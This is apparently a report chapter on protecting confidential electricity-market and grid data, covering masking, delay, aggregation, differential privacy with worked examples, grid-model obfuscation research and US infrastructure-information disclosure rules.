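The hardest decision is whether to publish separate results for each kind of data. A finding that one type of published table reveals far more than another would help an operator decide what to mask, but it would also show a competitor where to look. Evaluators could give the details to the affected operators first and publish them after the operators had changed their releases. Delaying publication would offer less protection for physical traces such as sound, because an owner may need years to replace the machines that produce them.

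## Masking, added noise and disclosure rules

An operator can redesign a published table much sooner than it can replace a noisy machine, which can take years. The operator can delay the release, mask names, publish only totals, withhold the data, publish synthetic data instead, or add random noise. Of these, only random noise can put a mathematical limit on what a reader learns, but it makes the data less accurate.

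Laws and regulations determine much of what operators must publish and may withhold. Officials mostly judge each document or dataset separately, even though readers can combine all the ones they find.

### What each method protects against

| Method | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rivals who want to react to current prices or plans | Lasting facts, such as a unit's physical limits, are just as useful later |
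| Masking names | Readers who do not compare the release with other records | Other public data may describe the same plant by name |
| Publishing totals | Readers who know little about the other members of the total | A reader who knows the others can subtract them |
| Withholding | Readers with no other source | Nobody else can use the data either |
| Synthetic data | Readers who want exact values | The artificial version may stay too close to the original |
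| Adding noise | All readers, up to a stated limit | Figures become less accurate, and each new release reveals a little more |

Combining two methods does not always add protection. PJM masks names and waits four months before publishing offers. Ravi notes that the delay does not stop anyone from matching the offers to named plants, because the federal records used for matching also appear within a few months.

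Synthetic data is artificial data that behaves like the original. *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2026) mentions a model of the European grid built from standard components, which its makers adjusted until the model reacted to a power-station outage much as the real grid does. A standard generator reveals nothing about a real one, but the adjustments add information about the real grid, and the method does not limit how much.

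Factories rarely have to publish their operating data, so they usually choose between withholding it and sharing it with a partner. *Privacy and Confidentiality Requirements Engineering for Process Data* (Haertel, Mangler and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic way to decide, developed with analysts at two manufacturers. Staff check whether each task name, timestamp or machine setting in a production record would reveal something competitors could use, then weigh that risk against the item's usefulness for the planned analysis.

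The method also traces how values depend on each other. If a company hid an oven's temperature but shared its heater power, a partner might be able to work out the temperature, so linked values need the same protection. The company's own staff make these judgements, and they may not know what an outsider could infer.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much one protected record can change the probability of any published result. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that only one of them contains the protected record. A publishing method satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

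Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1 it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 up to about 22,000 times as likely.

A common way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. The size of the noise, called its scale, is:

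scale = largest change that one record can make ÷ ε

Suppose an operator publishes the total capacity that a group of generating units offers, and no unit can change the total by more than 10 megawatts. The scale of the noise, which is also the average size of the error, is then 10 megawatts at ε = 1 and 100 megawatts under the stronger protection of ε = 0.1.

Suppose a rival knows that the other units offer exactly 500 megawatts and wants to know whether the last unit is offering 10 or nothing. An exact total of 510 would show that it is offering 10. If the operator instead publishes a noisy total of 520 at ε = 1, the rival can subtract 500, but the remaining 20 is the unit's offer plus an unknown amount of noise. A total of 520 is 2.7 times as likely if the unit is offering 10 as if it is offering nothing, so a rival who had thought the two equally likely would now be 73% sure that it is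 offering 10. With the same published total at ε = 0.1, the rival would be only 52% sure.

This rival already knows everything except the one protected fact, so learning more about the other units would not help. Nor would a more capable AI model, because no analysis can remove random noise from a single figure. But the guarantee limits only what the release adds to a reader's knowledge. If the rival had learned from another source that the unit always offers 10 megawatts, noise in the total would not hide it.

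Repeated releases weaken the protection. If the unit offers the same 10 megawatts every day and the operator adds fresh noise each time, the errors tend to cancel. A rival who averages 100 daily totals has about a tenth of the original error. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the budgets of separate releases, so 100 releases at ε = 0.1 use a total of 10.

An operator that wants to stay within ε = 1 for a whole year therefore has to divide that budget among its releases. The noise scale would be 3,650 megawatts for each of 365 daily totals, or 120 megawatts for each of 12 monthly totals.

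### A noisy release of electricity offers

Ravi used these principles to design an alternative to masked offer records and tested it on the Texas data. The release gives monthly totals for five groups of similar units, divided into seven price bands. It protects everything that one unit offers in a calendar year.

Ravi used bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise instead of Laplace noise. Under the study's accounting method, the Gaussian noise needed for a fixed yearly privacy budget grows only with the square root of the number of releases. Ravi also capped each unit's contribution at 600 megawatts, because otherwise the largest unit would determine how much noise every total needed.

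The table compares several versions for 2025. The attacker knows the offers of every other unit in the group and tries to estimate the share of the target's capacity offered at $250 per megawatt-hour or more.

| Release | ε for the year | Error in supply curve | Error in clearing price ($/MWh) | Attacker's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact totals | No limit | 7% | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Daily, ε = 4 each day | 164 | 9% | 2.3 | 0.92 |
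| Daily, ε = 1 each day | 25 | 23% | 10.4 | 0.62 |
| Daily, one budget for the year | 10 | 49% | 22.8 | 0.33 |
| Monthly, one budget for the year | 10 | 11% | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| Monthly, one budget for the year | 4 | 25% | 7.4 | 0.08 |

(The exact totals have a 7% error because of the 600-megawatt cap.)

A daily budget of 4 hides very little over a year. With the same yearly budget of 10, publishing monthly gives a supply curve within 11% of the truth, while publishing daily gives one that is off by 49%.

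The protection is weaker for an owner with several units at one plant, because the offers for those units tend to be similar. When the attacker treated all of a plant's units in a group as one target, the correlation at ε = 10 rose from 0.23 to 0.56. Protecting whole plants instead of units reduced the correlation to 0.30 but raised the error in the supply curve to 20%.

Ravi does not recommend a particular budget. Up to about ε = 10, a larger budget helped legitimate users more than it helped the attacker. Between 10 and 30, the attacker's correlation more than doubled, to 0.59, while the supply curve's error fell only from 11% to 7%. The US Census Bureau used a budget of 17.14 for people's records in its 2020 redistricting data, but it releases that data only once a decade.

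The figure of 0.23 is for one attack, which Ravi calls strong but not optimal. A better attack, perhaps one devised by an AI model, might infer more. The mathematical guarantee would still apply, but at ε = 10 a rival who began with even odds about some fact could, in the worst case, become more than 99.99% sure of it. At ε = 2 the limit is about 88%, but the supply curve would be off by 44%.

Whether the noisy data remains useful depends on what someone wants to measure. For a total, Ravi gives a simple approximation:

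correlation with the truth ≈ s / √(s² + n²)

Here, s is how much the true total varies from month to month, and n is the typical size of the noise. If s and n are equal, the correlation is about 0.71, and if n is three times s, it is about 0.32. At ε = 10, the capacity offered by combined-cycle plants, an efficient type of gas plant, had a correlation of 0.66 because it varies widely with the seasons. For combustion turbines, a smaller group, the correlation was 0.13.

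Monthly data also hides short emergencies, whether or not noise is added. During a cold spell in January 2026, the Texas price reached $1,817 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of $75 for the month. The capacity still available below $250 ranged from 5.5 to 36 gigawatts over the month, but a monthly release would give only one figure, 21 gigawatts. Anyone studying the emergency would need hourly data.

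### Releasing models of the grid

Engineers who study how electricity flows need a working model of the network, not just totals. In *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) added noise to the electrical properties of the lines in standard test networks. They left the topology unchanged, so the method did not hide which points connect.

Noise alone often made the networks unusable. A power network has to obey physical laws while keeping voltages and flows within limits, and once noise has randomly altered the line properties, it may be unable to do both. The researchers tested four networks with 30 to 118 connection points. All four still worked at the lowest noise level, but at 100 times that level, none worked in any of 100 attempts.

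Fioretto and colleagues therefore added a repair step. It looks for line properties that are close to the noisy ones, allow the network to work, and keep the cost of generation near its true value. With the repair, every network worked except in one case.

Requiring the repaired model to match the real network at several levels of demand instead of one made it more realistic but less private. When the researchers used seven or more levels on a 39-point network, up to 90% of the lines carrying the most power were the same in the real and released versions.

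A publisher can process noisy data in any way without weakening its protection, provided the processing uses no further confidential information. In *Realistic Differentially-Private Transmission Power Flow Data Release* (2021), Smith, Geth and colleagues objected that the 2019 repair used the generation cost calculated from the original network. Fioretto and colleagues had assumed that outsiders could already infer this cost from market prices. Smith and colleagues instead based their repair on the grid's total energy losses, which some operators publish, and extended the method to networks with about 4,700 connection points.

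Wu and Dvorkin studied models of how a grid's frequency changes after a disturbance. Engineers often simplify such models by removing some connection points while preserving the behaviour at the others. Many different networks can produce the same simplified model, but Wu and Dvorkin show that an analyst who already knows the original layout can sometimes recover the removed line properties exactly. In other cases infinitely many answers fit, so simplification hides these properties unless the analyst has more information.

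One method adds noise before simplifying the network, then adjusts the result to match public recordings of the grid's frequency. Such recordings exist for some real events, including the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. In tests on a 30-point network at ε = 0.5, the noisy models had a frequency error of about 0.012 hertz, which the adjustment reduced to about 0.004 hertz. Grids normally run at 50 or 60 hertz.

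The confidential values changed much more than the frequency did. Each generator's inertia, which measures how strongly the generator resists changes in frequency, was 10. At ε = 0.5, the method added noise with a scale of 6, then limited the result to a plausible range. The privacy guarantee at this ε covers differences of up to 1, so the noise hides whether the inertia is 10 or 11 much better than whether it is 10 or 30.

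However, the adjustment also moved the estimates of damping, another confidential property, closer to their true values. The guarantee still holds because the extra information came from a public recording, but an owner who wants to keep damping secret has to consider what both the recording and the model reveal. The test was small and simple, with six identical generators, and Wu and Dvorkin did not measure how well an attacker could recover the original values.

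### What the rules protect

Trade-secret law forbids acquiring secrets by improper means, such as the aerial photography of DuPont's half-built plant, but permits reverse engineering. It therefore gives an owner little protection when the source is a table that the law requires an operator to publish. Someone who matched masked offers to named plants using only public records would not have copied a secret file or broken a confidence, and a court would probably find it hard to call that improper. The owner therefore has to rely on how the operator designs the table.

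Security rules restrict who may see certain facts, regardless of their value to competitors. The US energy regulator, FERC, began limiting access to infrastructure information soon after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), FERC or the Secretary of Energy can designate information about critical electric infrastructure for protection.

FERC adopted the current procedures in 2016. In June 2026, six regional grid operators (ISOs and RTOs) and eight utilities asked FERC to strengthen them, in Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026). Their main complaint is that the rule covers only information that federal agencies hold, not information that operators share with one another or with developers, consultants and researchers.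 Much of this information is shared before anyone files it with FERC.

A strict operator cannot close this gap alone, because a detailed model of one region's network usually includes parts of its neighbours' networks. Someone refused by one operator may be able to get the same data from another. The petitioners want standard confidentiality agreements, and they want recipients to confirm that they have specific security measures in place. They cite a 2022 break-in at an engineering firm that exposed transmission data and model files from several utility projects.

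Demand for the data is growing as more companies apply to connect power stations and data centres. New York's grid operator alone has handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests for protected information a year. Companies have a reason to avoid the official security designation, which, according to the petition, offers little more protection than ordinary confidential treatment but carries more severe penalties for disclosure.

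The proposed agreements would help prevent leaks, but they would not affect inference from data that is already public. The petition is more relevant to inference because it raises the question of whether information should lose its protection early once someone has aggregated it or removed identifying details. Ravi's results are a reason for caution, because neither step reliably hid the offers of individual units. Market offers differ from infrastructure designs, though, and some aggregated network data may be quite safe.

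### The case for openness

Secrecy also has drawbacks, which can be harder to see than the harm from a leak. Ravi argues that releasing data with added noise would not weaken market oversight, because official monitors would keep the original records. But outsiders would have to trust the monitors. A researcher who suspected a company of withholding power on one cold evening could not check this with monthly totals.

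Masking may also withhold information from the wrong people. In Alberta, some companies could recognise a rival's offers without names, while most customers and researchers presumably could not. Alberta also provides the best evidence against openness, since publishing offers within minutes appears to have raised prices by about 4%. A 60-day delay prevents companies from reacting to the latest offers and keeps most of the benefit to researchers, who can still study the offers in detail later.

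Research on the grid needs realistic data. Fioretto and colleagues note that the US government started a programme in 2015 to produce better network models for researchers. The grid operators and utilities that want stricter rules also say that researchers need timely access to improve the grid's security and reliability, and that excessive protection could keep out new developers. A company planning a wind farm, for instance, needs to know whether the local network can carry the farm's output.

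Maps and location data have more immediate uses. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, point out that boat crews need accurate charts and emergency services need current maps. People who live or work near a hazardous site also need to know where it is. Removing a pipeline from a public map might make an attack slightly harder, but it could make a digger more likely to hit the pipeline by accident.

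Baker and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined how useful data on federal websites would be to an attacker. Two federal mapping agencies sponsored the work after officials removed some information from public websites following the 2001 attacks. The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites.

| Finding | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
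|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Less than 6% | At most 37 |
| Potentially useful and not available elsewhere | Less than 1% | At most 6 |
| Essential to an attack | None | 0 |

RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets that were both useful to attackers and unique. It also reports more than 300 sources of similar data outside the federal government, so removing a federal map would often have inconvenienced the public without denying an attacker much.

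The survey found that public data was more useful for choosing a target than for planning an attack, which requires current details about a site's interior, weaknesses and security. Baker and colleagues expected attackers to get those details from direct observation, textbooks, trade journals and people who knew the type of facility. They proposed that before restricting a dataset, officials ask whether it is useful to an attacker, whether the information is available elsewhere, and whether the security benefit of restricting it outweighs the loss to society.

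The survey is more than 20 years old and concerned physical attacks, so its percentages may not apply to the inference of commercial secrets. A competitor who wants a process recipe needs different facts from someone choosing a target to attack. The third question still applies, because a restriction that prevents one inference may also prevent thousands of ordinary uses.

### Rules that judge one dataset at a time

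Ravi linked some masked electricity offers to named plants by combining the offer data with federal records of power stations. Officials reviewing the two sources separately could reasonably approve the publication of both, since the offer data contains no company names and the power station records contain no offers.

US security rules generally apply to one item of information at a time. Under the eCFR's *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*, a FERC official decides whether "particular information" fits the legal definition of CEII. RAND's three questions also start from a single dataset. They cover whether the same information is available elsewhere, but not what the dataset would reveal when combined with others.

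This approach is easier to defend if combining records takes time and specialist knowledge. An AI model that can find obscure tables, explain their columns and write code to join them could reduce the need for both. The Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners warn that disclosures that seem low-risk "may compound" as people apply advanced analysis to them. Their warning concerns improperly disclosed data, and they give no example of AI reconstructing a confidential fact this way.

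Nobody has measured how many more people could match such records with AI's help. If the number is large, rules that rely on records being hard to combine will weaken most, while rules that limit what anyone can learn from a release, such as a small differential privacy budget, should be affected least.

Even a strict privacy budget would be hard to apply across institutions. A power station may appear in a market operator's offer records, one federal agency's list of generators and another's emissions data. Each institution could set its own budget, but the combined limit would be the sum of those budgets. Under the definition, publishing an exact figure leaves no finite limit on privacy loss, and the federal records contain many exact figures that researchers and the public use.

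A publisher could instead test a planned release against existing public data, as Ravi did, but it is difficult to choose which data to test against. The 629 datasets in the RAND survey form 197,506 possible pairs and about 41 million groups of three. No official could check them all by hand, but an AI model could look for the combinations most likely to matter. When it found one, the publisher would often need to change only the new release, leaving the existing records available to their current users.
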